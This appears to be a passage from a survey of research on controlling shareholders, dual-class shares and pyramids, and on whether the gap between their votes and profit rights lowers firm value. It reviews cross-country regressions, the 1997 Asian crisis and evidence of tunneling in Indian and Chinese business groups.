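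Separation can also protect a founder's long-term projects. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) in which a founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. With one share, one vote, poor early results may lead to a fight for control, so the founder picks the quick project. Dual-class shares remove this pressure, but they also protect founders who are lazy or wrong. The model therefore predicts that founders with strong reputations will choose dual-class shares, mainly in industries where slow projects are worth the most.

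Recent American listings partly fit this account, since founder-led technology companies make up much of the growth in dual-class shares. But Adams and Ferreira found little sign that the shares keep chief executives in their jobs. In the ten years after listing, the chief executive at the time of listing could expect to serve 6.2 years in a dual-class company and 6.5 in a single-class one. For founders, the difference was about seven weeks, with a plausible range from six months shorter to nine months longer in dual-class companies. This counts against simple versions of the entrenchment story and against Chemmanur and Jiao, though not decisively, because a founder can hand over the top job and keep the votes.

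Extra votes can also help a large shareholder monitor professional managers. Suppose the managers could waste $10 million, and a shareholder with a majority of the votes could stop them at a personal cost of $2 million. Burkart and Lee's reasoning implies that a 20% share of the profits is enough to make stopping them worthwhile. Requiring the shareholder to own half the company would tie up more of the shareholder's wealth for no extra benefit. But the same votes also make it easier for the shareholder to take the $10 million.

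De La Bruslerie argues in *Dual class shares design in corporate firms* (2026) that founders and investors may in effect agree on the wedge. In his simulations, 10 or 20 votes per share make sense only for companies with very specialized assets or excellent prospects. Almeida and Wolfenzon (2005) argue that families build pyramids to finance new companies from the retained earnings of old ones, particularly when outsiders expect heavy diversion and are reluctant to invest. If so, a wedge could accompany low company value without causing it.

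### Predictions that data could refute

- Among companies with secure controllers and similar prospects, value should rise with the controller's share of the profits. If companies whose controllers have 10% are worth as much as those whose controllers have 50%, the diversion model is in trouble.
- That rise should be smaller in countries with stronger legal protection. A failure here would count mainly against the quadratic cost.
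- Extra votes should lower value while the controller can still lose a vote or a takeover fight, and should stop mattering once control is safe.
- If bad projects do most of the damage, value should drop ever more steeply as the controller's profit share approaches zero. If diversion at a quadratic cost does most of it, the decline should be steady.
- Within a business group, money should move towards the companies in which the controller has the largest share of the profits. Shifting $100 from a company where that share is 10% to one where it is 60% gains the controller $50, before costs.
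- Controllers with small profit shares should pay low dividends, hold on to assets and turn down good offers for the company. If takeovers instead become more common when insiders' profit shares fall and their votes stay the same, Ferreira and colleagues have the better account of control sales.
- Wedges should do the least harm, and perhaps some good, in companies whose founders have strong reputations and slow projects. The balance may shift as a company ages, as in the life-cycle model of Kim, Levit and Michaely.
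- Investors who buy after the wedge is public should earn ordinary returns, because they pay less for the shares. Persistently poor returns would mean that they had underestimated the harm.

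## Comparisons of firm value across companies

The simplest test of the theory compares many companies at one date to see whether those with wide wedges are worth less. Companies also differ in other ways, so researchers use regressions to estimate how value varies with ownership among companies of similar size, growth and industry. Claessens and colleagues published the best-known regressions in 2002, and later researchers have mostly extended or disputed them.

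### East Asia in 1996

The 1,301 companies in the sample made up about 37% of those listed in the eight economies. Claessens and colleagues first plotted average q against the largest shareholder's stake. Value generally rose with that shareholder's share of profits, but it dipped at shares of 41% to 50% and peaked at 51% to 55%. Average value was highest in companies without a wedge and lowest in those with a wedge of more than 35 percentage points. However, companies with wedges of 11 to 15 points were worth more than those with wedges of 1 to 10 points, and value fell steadily only beyond about 15 points.

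They then ran a regression controlling for each company's sales growth, capital spending, age, size and industry, and allowing for similarities among companies in the same economy. Each extra percentage point of cash-flow rights was associated with a q 0.0073 higher, and each extra percentage point of wedge with a q 0.0103 lower. Both estimates are more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

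One standard deviation across companies was about 12 percentage points for cash-flow rights and 7 for the wedge. A company whose largest shareholder had cash-flow rights one standard deviation higher was worth 6.4% more relative to its assets, and one with a wedge one standard deviation wider was worth 5.3% less. These differences are substantial, although the whole equation explains only about 7% of the variation in value.

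Most of the discount came from companies with wide wedges. Half the companies with a wedge had one below 15.1 percentage points, and their q was about the same as that of companies with none. Above that level, q was a further 0.126 lower, or about 9% of the average q.

The result held when Claessens and colleagues treated each business group as a single observation, which guards against counting one family's companies many times. The coefficient on the wedge was also negative in each of the eight economies separately, and statistically significant in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. The coefficient on ownership was less consistent. It was negative in Taiwan and Singapore, though Singapore's turned positive when they excluded state-controlled companies.

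### Separating votes from profits

It is tempting to read the two coefficients as the benefit of ownership and the harm of control, but the wedge already contains ownership. Let O be the controller's percentage of the profits, C the percentage of the votes, and a everything else in the equation. Then

q = a + 0.0073 × O − 0.0103 × (C − O)

q = a + 0.0176 × O − 0.0103 × C

The second line rearranges the first, but its coefficient on ownership is much larger. The 0.0073 is the gain when the shares of votes and profits both rise by one point, as they do under one share, one vote. It equals the 0.0176 gained from an extra point of profits minus the 0.0103 lost from an extra point of votes.

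The predicted difference in q for a 20-point wedge therefore depends on the company used for comparison. If a family has 30% of the votes and 10% of the profits, its company's predicted q is 0.35 lower than that of a company whose controller has the same share of votes but 30% of the profits. It is 0.21 lower than that of a company whose controller has the same share of profits but only 10% of the votes.

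The wedge's own coefficient depends on what else is in the equation. With votes in place of ownership as the other variable, the same equation becomes

q = a + 0.0073 × C − 0.0176 × (C − O)

In this version, the wedge appears 70% more harmful, although the data and the predictions are the same. Its coefficient would be negative even if votes had no effect on value, because a wider wedge with the same votes means a smaller share of the profits. Researchers who use the wedge without controlling for ownership have a similar problem.

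Claessens and colleagues did control for ownership, so their −0.0103 should measure the effect of votes. But this works only if value rises with ownership in a straight line. Adams and Ferreira suspect that it doesn't, and that the wedge may be picking up the curve. Suppose that votes have no effect, and that q rises with the controller's share of the profits up to 20% and is flat after that:

| Votes | Profits | Wedge | q |
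|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 35% | 35% | 0 | 1.4 |

A straight-line regression on ownership and the wedge fits these three companies perfectly, with a coefficient of zero on ownership and −0.0133 on the wedge. This attributes the whole difference to the wedge, even though the first company's only problem is that its controller owns too little. The dips and peaks in the East Asian plots make this a reasonable worry.

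One remedy is to include insiders' voting rights and cash-flow rights as separate variables and allow each to have a nonlinear effect on firm value. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick assembled a large sample of American dual-class companies to do this in *Incentives vs. Control* (2004). The final version, *Extreme Governance* (2010), found strong evidence that value rises with insiders' cash-flow rights and falls with their voting rights. The estimates were similar but less certain when the researchers used instrumental variables to account for companies choosing their own ownership structure. The benefit of additional cash-flow rights shrinks as insiders hold more of them, and the harm from additional votes shrinks in the same way. The diminishing harm from votes is roughly what one would expect if votes matter most when a controller can still be outvoted.

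Simply comparing dual-class companies with other companies can miss these effects. In a 2006 draft that Adams and Ferreira describe, Gompers and colleagues found no significant difference in q between dual-class and other American companies. Insiders in the dual-class companies had roughly 60% of the votes and 40% of the profits, and they had a majority of the votes without a majority of the profits in only a third of these companies. The positive effect of their share of profits and the negative effect of their votes may have largely canceled out. With the East Asian coefficients, 40% of the profits would add 0.70 to q and 60% of the votes would subtract 0.62, though these coefficients may not apply to American companies.

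### Richer countries

La Porta and colleagues ran similar regressions on 539 companies, roughly the 20 largest with a controlling shareholder in each of 27 rich countries. Value again rose with the controller's share of the profits, but only slightly. An increase in that share from 20% to 30% was associated with a q 0.026 higher in civil-law countries such as France and 0.016 higher in common-law countries such as Britain, where the law generally protects shareholders better. Their model with a quadratic cost of diversion predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap was far from statistically significant. The wedge was not significant either when they added it to the regression.

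Adams and Ferreira think this supports another explanation for the East Asian discount. Countries with weak investor protection may have both wide wedges and low share prices, without one causing the other. But differences between countries can't fully explain the discount, because Claessens and colleagues found a negative coefficient within every economy they studied.

A more likely reason for the disagreement is that La Porta and colleagues' sample was poorly suited to detecting a wedge effect. The average wedge was only about 10 points, below the level at which the East Asian discount appeared, and in Japan, Ireland and the United States it was about 1 point. The companies were also very large, and the public watches the controlling shareholders of such companies closely. La Porta and colleagues warned that control rights and cash-flow rights were hard to tell apart in their data.

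*Incentive and Entrenchment Effects in European Ownership* (Bennedsen and Nielsen, 2009) covers 4,096 companies in 14 Western European countries, with values averaged over 1996 to 1998. The study compares companies only with others in the same country, so fixed differences in national law don't affect the comparison. Companies with dual-class shares, a pyramid or a similar device had a q 0.18 lower than that of other companies, a discount of about 14%.

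The discount on the shares would be larger than the discount in q. Researchers count debt at book value, so a lower q comes entirely from the share price. If a company's debt equals 60% of its assets, a fall in q from 1.36 to 1.18 means the value of its shares falls 24%, from 76 to 58 cents per dollar of assets.

Bennedsen and Nielsen found that, despite the discount, companies with these devices had similar operating profits, dividend yields and growth to other companies, and were no more likely to go bankrupt. They suggest that controllers may take their money after the company has earned it, but the discount may also be partly an artifact. The similar dividend yields are less reassuring than they look, because yield is the dividend divided by the share price. An equal yield on a lower-priced share therefore means a smaller dividend relative to the company's assets.

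Other samples give mixed results. In *Controlling Shareholders and Firm Value*, Larrain and Tapia (2013) found no significant link between the wedge and value in Chile from 1990 to 2009, and argued that both weak controllers and talented buyers can end up with wide wedges. Adams and Ferreira also review several studies from 2003 and 2004. Maury and Pajuste found that Finnish companies with a higher ratio of votes to profits had a lower q. In Sweden, Cronqvist and Nilsson found lower values where controllers had more votes, but neither votes nor profits were significant when the regression included both. Lins studied 1,433 companies in 18 emerging markets and found that managers' control through pyramids was associated with a value about 6% lower. However, he usually lacked data on the managers' cash-flow rights, so the discount could come from low ownership, high control or both.

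### Families, devices and the law

The discount is clearest when a family controls the company. In East Asia, Claessens and colleagues found a significant wedge effect among the 908 companies whose largest shareholder was a family, a weaker one among 111 state-controlled companies, and none among the 282 controlled by widely held companies or financial institutions. But the family result lost significance when they replaced the size of the wedge with yes/no measures.

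Bennedsen and Nielsen found the same pattern in Europe, where it held for both kinds of measure. Having one of the devices was associated with a q 0.14 lower in companies without family control and 0.33 lower (a 23% discount) in family companies. If a family member also helped run the company, the discount was about 26%. They argue that extra votes help an owner supervise hired managers, but a family that manages the company itself has nobody to supervise, so only the harm remains. Family companies without a wedge were worth around 13% more than other companies.

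The European discount was also larger where the controller's share of the profits was below the median, at about 17%. This fits the theory that controllers with small stakes do the most damage, but it doesn't show whether value falls more and more steeply as the stake approaches zero, as it should if bad projects are the main problem. To test that, researchers would need to compare controllers with 10%, 5% and 1% of the profits, not just two halves of a sample.

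There is less agreement about which device lowers firm value most. Pyramids, cross-holdings and dual-class shares all had negative coefficients in East Asia, but none was individually significant. Claessens and colleagues concluded that the separation mattered more than the device used to achieve it. That may be right, but dual-class shares were rare in the region, so their test had little chance of detecting a distinct effect for them. Bennedsen and Nielsen studied many more dual-class companies and found a discount of 19% for them, against 8% for companies in pyramids. They found no significant effect for cross-holdings.

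Some of the difference in value between dual-class companies and companies in pyramids may have little to do with diversion. By 2005, companies in pyramids were about 13 percentage points more likely than dual-class companies to have merged or been bought, so investors may have been paying for the chance of a takeover premium. Researchers also usually value a founder's unlisted high-vote shares at the price of the listed low-vote shares. If the founder's shares are worth more, this makes dual-class companies look less valuable than they are.

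The choice between a difference and a ratio also affects which devices seem to matter. Adams and Ferreira describe a 2006 draft by Villalonga and Amit on family firms, which covered 515 companies from the Fortune 500 between 1994 and 2000. When Villalonga and Amit measured the wedge as a difference, dual-class shares lowered q, while pyramids and voting agreements had no effect. When they used a ratio, dual-class shares had no effect, and pyramids and voting agreements raised q. These results are weak evidence because they depend on how the wedge is measured, and the sample contained too few pyramids to conclude that pyramids are good for American shareholders.

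The results on legal protection also conflict. The discount Lins found was about twice as large in countries with weak protection, as one might expect if the law restrains controllers. Bennedsen and Nielsen found the opposite, with a discount of around 20% in Britain, Ireland and Scandinavia and none in the European countries with the weakest protection. They suggest that where the law is weak, the benefit of a powerful owner's supervision of managers offsets the harm from the owner's entrenchment. This could be true within Europe, but it doesn't explain Lins's result.

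### How much of this holds up

The table puts the main estimates on roughly the same scale, as percentages of a typical q.

| Study | Companies compared | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| Claessens and colleagues | Controller has 10 points less of the profits, same votes | −12% |
| Claessens and colleagues | Controller has 10 points more of the votes, same profits | −7% |
| La Porta and colleagues | Controller has 10 points less of the profits, civil-law countries | −2% |
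| Bennedsen and Nielsen | Wedge is 10 points wider | −3% |
| Bennedsen and Nielsen | Any device against none | −14% |
| Gompers and colleagues | Dual-class against single-class | Not significant |

The most robust result is that companies are worth more when the controller has a larger share of the profits. It appears in East Asia, in the 27 rich countries and among American dual-class companies, although its size varies a lot and the Finnish and Swedish studies did not find it. There is also good evidence from East Asia and the American dual-class companies that extra votes lower value, but this result is more likely to disappear when researchers change the sample or the equation. The larger discount when a family is in control appears on two continents. No comparable evidence supports a ranking of the devices that create the wedge, or the claim that every wedge, however small, lowers value.

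Adams and Ferreira still considered the evidence on value inconclusive in 2026, and believed that much of the negative association in the older studies came from cash-flow rights rather than votes. The East Asian equation partly supports this view, since a one-point decrease in cash-flow rights is associated with a larger fall in value than a one-point increase in votes. But the coefficient on votes is still sizable, so attributing the whole wedge effect to cash-flow rights would go too far.

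A regression on one year's data compares different companies, so even a perfect one could not show what happens when a particular company's wedge widens. Founders choose their ownership structures, and the ones who choose wide wedges may have had worse companies to begin with. A low q also cannot show whether the controller has taken money or wasted it, because outside shareholders lose it either way. It may also reflect what investors fear rather than anything that has happened yet. The East Asian share prices all date from the end of 1996, when investors could have been too suspicious of controlling families or not suspicious enough.

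## The 1997 Asian financial crisis as a test

On July 2, 1997, Thailand stopped defending its currency, the baht. Within months, currencies and share prices had also collapsed in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea, and foreign banks wanted repayment of short-term loans they normally renewed. The crisis gave economists a better test of the wedge than a comparison of companies at a single date. Companies with wide wedges were already worth less at the end of 1996, but perhaps only because they were in worse businesses. If so, their share prices already reflected the problem, and there was no obvious reason for those prices to fall more than other companies' once the crisis began.

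In *Expropriation of Minority Shareholders in East Asia*, Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2000) recorded ownership as of December 1996 or the end of that financial year. The wedges in their data also could not, therefore, reflect controllers rearranging their holdings in response to the crash.

### How falling returns change the controller's choice

The usual argument is that a controller has less reason to leave money in a company when the company has nothing good to do with it. The diversion model described earlier leaves this out, because there the controller takes a cut of profits that the company has already earned. Suppose instead that the company has a dollar in hand. The controller can take a fraction s of it now, at a cost of ks²/2, and the rest stays in the company and earns a gross return R. With a share α of the profits, the controller gets

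αR(1 − s) + s − ks²/2

and does best by taking

s = (1 − αR) / k

When R falls, s rises. The table shows what happens if a crisis cuts R from 1.2 to 0.8. The fall in R alone would reduce the company's value by a third.

| Controller's share of profits | Legal protection (k) | Diverted before | Diverted in the crisis | Fall in value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Strong (4) | 10% | 15% | 37% |
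| 50% | Weak (2) | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| 10% | Strong (4) | 22% | 23% | 34% |
| 10% | Weak (2) | 44% | 46% | 36% |

Companies fall further where the law is weak, as expected, but those whose controllers are entitled to only 10% of the profits fall less than the others. These controllers already cared little about the company's returns, so a drop in returns barely changes their behavior. The prediction that companies with wide wedges fall further therefore needs another assumption.

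Reputation is probably the best explanation. Suppose that in good times both controllers take only 5%, because they hope to sell more shares and need investors to trust them. The crisis ends that hope, so each now takes as much as the formula allows. With strong legal protection, the company with the 50% controller then loses 40% of its value, and the one with the 10% controller loses 46%. Shares in companies with wide wedges could also fall further without any extra diversion, if investors had ignored wedges during the boom and began to worry about them in the crash.

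### Countries with weak protection

The first evidence came from comparing countries. Johnson, Boone and colleagues (2000), in *Corporate governance in the Asian financial crisis*, studied why currencies and stock markets fell much more in some of 25 emerging markets than in others in 1997 and 1998. Measures of corporate governance, particularly how effectively minority shareholders were protected, explained the falls better than the standard macroeconomic measures did. Johnson and colleagues suggest that worse prospects lead to more expropriation where governance is weak, as in the table above.

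This result is striking, but 25 countries is a small sample, and countries that protect shareholders badly tend to have other weak institutions too. Legal protection could also matter in a crisis because it makes investors more willing to buy shares when banks stop lending, which can help companies survive a credit crunch. *Spare Tire? Stock Markets, Banking Crises, and Economic Recoveries* followed companies in 36 countries from 1990 to 2011, using an index of how well the law prevents insiders from enriching themselves at shareholders' expense. Banking crises did less damage to profits, employment and investment efficiency in countries that scored well, and companies there found it easier to keep issuing shares. Weak protection could therefore make a crisis worse even if controllers take no more from shareholders than they did before.

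Country averages also cannot show whether companies with wide wedges suffered more than their neighbors under the same laws.

### Companies with and without a wedge

Lemmon and Lins (2003), in *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, studied 800 companies in eight East Asian countries. During the crisis, companies whose managers had a high level of control rights and a smaller share of the cash-flow rights had stock returns 10 to 20 percentage points lower than those of other companies.

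An earlier version of the study, Lemmon and Lins (2001), also used Tobin's q. In companies whose minority shareholders were most exposed to expropriation, q fell 12% more than in other companies, and stock returns were about 9% a year lower. These results held after Lemmon and Lins controlled for country, industry, the strength of legal institutions and company risk.

The 12% is large compared with the discount that already existed. In the 1996 data, companies with wedges of more than about 15 points had a q roughly 9% below average. If the same companies then lost a further 12% relative to the rest, their discount would have grown to about 20%. (The two studies sorted companies differently, so this is only a rough guide.)

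Lemmon and Lins also checked the period before the crisis, and found no sign that the performance of companies with a wedge was changing differently from that of companies without one. A slow decline that was already under way is therefore unlikely to explain a gap that opened only in July 1997. But the check can't rule out that companies with a wedge were more fragile all along, in ways that didn't affect their performance until the crisis.

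Korea provides a second test within a single legal system. Baek, Kang and Park (2004), in *Corporate governance and firm value*, found that share prices fell further in companies where the controlling shareholder's votes exceeded their cash-flow rights. Prices fell less in companies that had large foreign shareholders unconnected to the controller, disclosed more, or could raise money from several sources. They fell further in companies that had borrowed more from their main bank.

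They also found that among companies in the chaebols, Korea's family-controlled business groups, those with more concentrated family ownership had larger losses. The incentive effect predicts the reverse, since a family with more of the profits has more to lose. Perhaps a larger family holding in a chaebol company mainly meant more secure control. The simple model above also allows for this result, because in that model a controller with a large stake is the one who changes behavior when returns collapse.

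Mitton (2002), in *A Cross-Firm Analysis of the Impact of Corporate Governance on the East Asian Financial Crisis*, studied 398 companies in Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Share prices held up significantly better in companies that had a Big Six auditor or American depositary receipts, which let investors trade a foreign company's shares in the United States and usually require the company to disclose more. They also held up better in companies that had large outside shareholders or kept to one line of business. Mitton concluded that a company can give its minority shareholders some protection even where the law does not.

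A company's choice of auditor is not random. A controller who plans to treat shareholders well has more reason to pay for a strict auditor, and foreign investors presumably preferred healthy companies in the first place. The results on disclosure and outside shareholders fit the idea that investors feared diversion, but they are indirect evidence about the wedge.

### Other reasons for the larger falls

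Measuring ownership before the crash rules out the crash as a cause of the wedges, but it does not make the wedges random. Adams and Ferreira quote a suggestion by Lins that managers who expect their company to earn less may deliberately reduce their share of the profits while keeping their votes. Insiders may well have known which companies would struggle in a downturn, even though hardly anyone foresaw the crisis. A wide wedge in 1996 could then have reflected insiders' expectations of poor performance rather than caused that performance.

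Debt is a more ordinary explanation. In 1997 the average Korean company had $3.96 of debt for each dollar of equity, compared with 86 cents in Taiwan. A 10% fall in the value of assets would reduce shareholders' equity by about half in the Korean company and by less than a fifth in the Taiwanese one. Controllers who want to keep their votes have a reason to borrow instead of selling shares, so companies with wide wedges may have had more debt than others in the same country. Their shares would then have fallen further even if their controllers were honest.

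Tobin's q is less exposed to this problem because it counts debt as well as shares. If a company's assets lose 10% of their value, its q falls by about 10% however much it has borrowed, at least while lenders still expect repayment. The 12% difference in q is therefore harder to explain by debt than the difference in stock returns. But heavy borrowers may have had to sell factories cheaply or abandon good projects, which would also reduce q.

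Some companies also lost political favors. In Malaysia, politically connected companies lost about $60 billion of market value between July 1997 and August 1998, and roughly 9% of this loss occurred because their connections became less valuable. If controlling families with wide wedges were also better connected, their companies lost value partly because the government could no longer help them.

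Business groups complicate the comparison further. A company's share price may have fallen because its sister companies were failing and investors expected it to rescue them. Friedman, Johnson and Mitton (2003) also argue that controllers sometimes use private funds to keep a weak company alive. Such support would make share prices fall less at companies with wide wedges, so the measured gap could understate the harm from diversion at other companies.

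### Fear of diversion and actual diversion

Share prices in the crisis, like those in 1996, show what investors feared rather than how much money controllers took. Company accounts come closer to measuring the amount taken. Joh (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Profitability*, examined 5,829 Korean companies, many of them unlisted, between 1993 and 1997. Companies with a large gap between control and ownership were less profitable, after allowing for company and industry characteristics, and the relationship was stronger in listed companies than in private ones. This pattern is reasonably consistent with controllers diverting money, since listed companies have more outside shareholders to take it from, but bad investments could also explain it.

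Joh's results support the case against the wedge by suggesting that investors had something real to fear. But they also weaken it, since they mean that Korean companies with wide wedges entered the crisis with lower profits, which would have left them more vulnerable whatever their controllers did next. This doesn't contradict the pre-crisis check by Lemmon and Lins, who compared *changes* in performance, because a company can be less profitable than its peers for years without the gap widening.

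In *Do controlling shareholders' expropriation incentives imply a link between corporate governance and firm value?*, Bae, Baek and colleagues (2012) built a model in which controlling shareholders are more tempted to expropriate during a crisis and less tempted afterwards. The model predicts that badly governed companies lose more in the crash and gain more in the recovery. Bae and colleagues found both patterns in Asia, and consistent evidence among Latin American companies around the Argentine crisis of 2001.

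The rebound suggests that theft during the crisis explains only part of the fall in share prices, because money that a controller has already moved to a private account does not come back when the economy improves. Investors must have marked the shares down partly for diversion they expected later, and then expected less of it as prospects improved.

Ordinary risk produces the same pattern. Shares that are unusually sensitive to the economy fall more in a crash and rise more in a recovery, with or without a wedge. *The Control Risk Premium* argues for this explanation using American dual-class companies, most of them controlled by founding families. The family-controlled ones earned abnormal returns of 3.5 percentage points a year, and the effect was strongest in periods of economic uncertainty. This suggests that investors demand extra returns for holding these shares, and that demand can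 lower the price even if the company pays outsiders just as much. For example, a share that will pay $5 a year forever is worth $62.50 to investors who require 8%, and about $43.50 to investors who require 11.5%.

But the risk and diversion explanations can both be true. If controllers take more when times are bad, outside shareholders lose most when they can least afford it, and they will reasonably demand a premium for that. Researchers need to see the transactions themselves to tell whether controllers are taking more in bad times or the family is just in a cyclical business.

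### The crises of 2008 and 2020

Lins, Volpin and Wagner (2013), in *Does Family Control Matter?*, studied more than 8,500 companies in 35 countries during the global financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Family-controlled companies performed significantly worse than others. They also cut investment more, and deeper cuts were associated with worse performance. Lins and colleagues conclude that families were trying to preserve the company and their control of it at outside shareholders' expense.

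This extends the pattern well beyond Asia, though it suggests a different kind of harm. A family that turns down good projects to avoid losing control protects a private benefit but takes no cash out of the company. The main comparison was also between family companies and others. The European evidence showed that family companies without a wedge can be worth more than average, so a result for all family companies is weak evidence of how much the wedge contributed.

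The pandemic produced nearly the opposite result. Ding, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Corporate Immunity to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, followed more than 6,700 companies in 61 economies in early 2020 and found that the share prices of family-controlled companies held up better than others. So did those of companies with more cash, less debt and less entrenched executives. Unlike in 1997, markets recovered within months and governments lent freely, so controllers had less reason to give up on their companies' future or on selling more shares. The advantage of family control was greatest where the family held its shares directly and left management to someone else. A family that holds ordinary shares directly has no pyramid and no wedge, so the 2020 result is compatible with harm from wedges, though it counts against the idea that family control is always a liability in a crisis.

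## Evidence that money is moved out of controlled firms

A low share price can reflect diversion, bad investment or investors' suspicion, so some researchers have looked for the diverted money itself. This is hard because controllers who divert money have reason to hide it. One method is to estimate how much profit a company should have reported and check whether any is missing. Other researchers have studied deals between companies and their controllers, decisions about pay and investment, and the prices that buyers pay for votes.

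### Missing profits in Indian business groups

In the late 1990s, the Indian company Kalyani Steels had over two-thirds of its net worth invested in other companies in its business group, and it earned less than 1% a year on those investments. In *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002) wanted a test that did not depend on such anecdotes. They used industry-wide rises and falls in profits, which no single company controls. If the steel industry does well, a steel company's profits should rise. But if the controlling family has only a small claim on those profits, it has a reason to shift part of the windfall to another of its companies where its claim is larger.

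For each company and year, Bertrand and colleagues predicted profit by multiplying the company's assets by the return on assets of all the other companies in its industry. They then estimated how much the company's reported profit rose with each extra rupee of predicted profit, comparing the company only with itself in other years. They also added up the predicted profits of the other companies in the same group, to see whether a company reported more profit when its sister companies' industries did well.

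Their data were about 18,600 annual accounts from 1989 to 1999, 7,500 of them from group companies. They could not trace holdings through chains of companies, so they used the directors' shareholding as a rough measure of the family's share of profits.

For each extra rupee of predicted profit, reported profit rose by 1.05 rupees at independent companies and by 0.30 rupees less at group companies. The shortfall was largest at group companies whose directors owned only a small stake. If a boom is predicted to add 100 rupees to a group company's profit, these estimates imply that a company whose directors own none of its shares would report about 71 of them, and one whose directors own 10% would report about 96.

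Some of the missing money seemed to reappear elsewhere in the group. For every 100 rupees of extra predicted profit at one company, each sister company reported 1.1 rupees more. Bertrand and colleagues multiply 1.1 by 15, the average number of companies in a group, and conclude that about 61% of a typical shortfall of 27 rupees reappeared. A company in a group of 15 has only 14 sisters, however, which would lower the figure to 57%. The rest may have been lost in the transfer or gone to private companies outside the data.

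The transfers also seemed to run in one direction. Each sister company gained about 1.6 rupees per 100 when a company with low director ownership had a good year, but nothing when a company with high director ownership did. This counts against the idea that group companies were simply insuring each other, since insurance would send money both ways.

The evidence on who received the money is weaker. It should have gone to the companies where directors owned the most, but the top third of companies by director ownership gained slightly less than the others from their sister companies' good years. Only the company at the top of each group gained more, at 2.0 rupees per 100 compared with 1.2, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

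The shortfall appeared in non-operating profit, which includes interest, write-offs of bad debts and one-off losses. It did not appear in operating profit, which Bertrand and colleagues define as sales minus materials, energy and wages. This suggests that families were not mainly tunneling by having one company sell goods cheaply to another.

### A challenge to the Indian result

Siegel and Choudhury (2012) argue in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* that the finding of missing profits is mostly a mistake. The original database left out companies that had failed or stopped reporting. After its publisher restored them and widened its coverage, the database contained more than 47,000 accounts for the same years.

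Siegel and Choudhury's main objection is that companies in the same industry can compete in different ways. Indian group companies did more manufacturing, while independent companies more often resold finished goods. Group companies paid 5.4% of their sales in excise tax and independent companies paid 3.2%, a difference Siegel and Choudhury use as a sign that group companies added more value. When demand jumps, a reseller can sell more, but a manufacturer also has to run and repair its machines. A group company could therefore keep less of a windfall even if nobody moved money out of it.

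They illustrate this with two coal companies in West Bengal. From 2002 to 2004, profit before depreciation, interest and tax was between 17% and 47% of sales at Gujarat NRE Coke, an independent company, and 4% or 5% at Himadri Chemicals, which belonged to a group. Himadri made a wider range of products and spent more on fuel. But the gap in profit was 43 percentage points in 2004 and the gap in fuel costs was only 7, so fuel explains little of the difference in profit.

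Energy costs are also a poor explanation for the original result. Bertrand and colleagues had already subtracted energy from operating profit, and on that measure group companies responded to booms at least as strongly as independent ones. Marketing, repairs and miscellaneous expenses are better candidates, because they fall in the remainder, where the shortfall appeared. Siegel and Choudhury estimate that these expenses rose by about 8 rupees more in group companies for each 100 rupees of predicted profit, compared with a gap of about 37 rupees to be explained. Group companies also set aside more for bad debts in good years. Siegel and Choudhury treat this as an ordinary business cost, but a family could move money by having one company lend to another and not repay the loan.

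Siegel and Choudhury's statistical objection is stronger. A company with unusually high profits one year will often have them the next, so eleven years of accounts from one company contain much less information than accounts from eleven companies. Large companies' profits also vary by more rupees. Bertrand and colleagues did not allow for either problem. When Siegel and Choudhury did, using accounts from 1989 to 2008, the estimated shortfall hardly changed, at about 0.29 per rupee, but its standard error rose from 0.015 to 0.295. The plausible range then runs from a shortfall of 0.87 per rupee to a gain of 0.28.

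Siegel and Choudhury say that this reverses the earlier finding and that they have no evidence that groups expropriate on average. The second claim is fair, but "reverses" is too strong, because the range is wide enough to include both no tunneling and more tunneling than Bertrand and colleagues reported. In some of the equations with more control variables, the shortfall was above 0.4 and borderline statistically significant. Siegel and Choudhury also concede that families might hide tunneling in operating costs, though they think honest manufacturing is the simpler explanation.

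Two of their other results weaken the tunneling account more. They found that group companies did not respond systematically when other companies in the same group had good years, which removes the main evidence that money taken from one company reached another. They also found that group companies benefited less from booms when their directors owned larger stakes, the opposite of the original pattern. This last result is fragile because the method compares each company with itself over time, and most companies in the ownership data appear for only one year.

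The method is still clever, and it could work well with complete ownership data and better cost data. But 30% is not a reliable estimate of how much Indian families took, and the Indian evidence is not enough to tell whether they took more where their share of profits was smaller.

### Deals between companies and their controllers

Loans are easier to trace than missing profits. A controller can have a listed company lend to another business the controller owns, which then never repays the loan. Even a repaid loan can transfer money. If a company lends 100 million yuan without interest for three years when the market rate is 6%, it gives up about 18 million yuan in interest.

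Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010), in *Tunneling through intercorporate loans*, found that controlling shareholders used such loans to take billions of yuan from hundreds of Chinese listed companies between 1996 and 2006. This evidence is much harder to explain away than a shortfall in a regression. It shows that tunneling can happen on a large scale, but it doesn't by itself show that the wedge causes it. Controllers without a wedge also gain from unrepaid loans, because the other shareholders bear part of the loss.

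Controllers sometimes put money into a company instead, which economists call *propping*. A controller might do this to keep a company alive so that it can later pay dividends or be tunneled from. In *Tunneling and propping up*, Cheung, Jing and colleagues examined deals between Chinese listed companies and their controlling shareholders in 2001 and 2002. They found both tunneling and propping, but more tunneling. *Related Lending* covers loans between Chinese listed companies and related parties from 2001 to 2005, and reports that tunneling loans were larger and more frequent than propping loans. Counting only the money leaving these companies would therefore overstate minority shareholders' losses.

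Hong Kong's listed companies announce many of their deals with controlling shareholders, so researchers can see how investors react. Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2006), in *Tunneling, propping, and expropriation*, compared these announcements with those of similar deals between unrelated parties. Share prices fell significantly, relative to what one would otherwise expect, after the deals with controlling shareholders, and did significantly worse than after the unrelated ones. Investors may dislike asset purchases, for example, whoever the seller is, so the comparison helps separate that reaction from their response to the controller's involvement.

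Cheung and colleagues found only limited evidence that these companies had traded at a discount beforehand. If investors had expected the deals, they would have paid less for the shares from the start and the announcements would have moved prices less, so at least some investors were surprised. The valuation comparisons described earlier could therefore miss part of the harm, because a company whose controller has not yet made a bad deal may look as valuable as any other.

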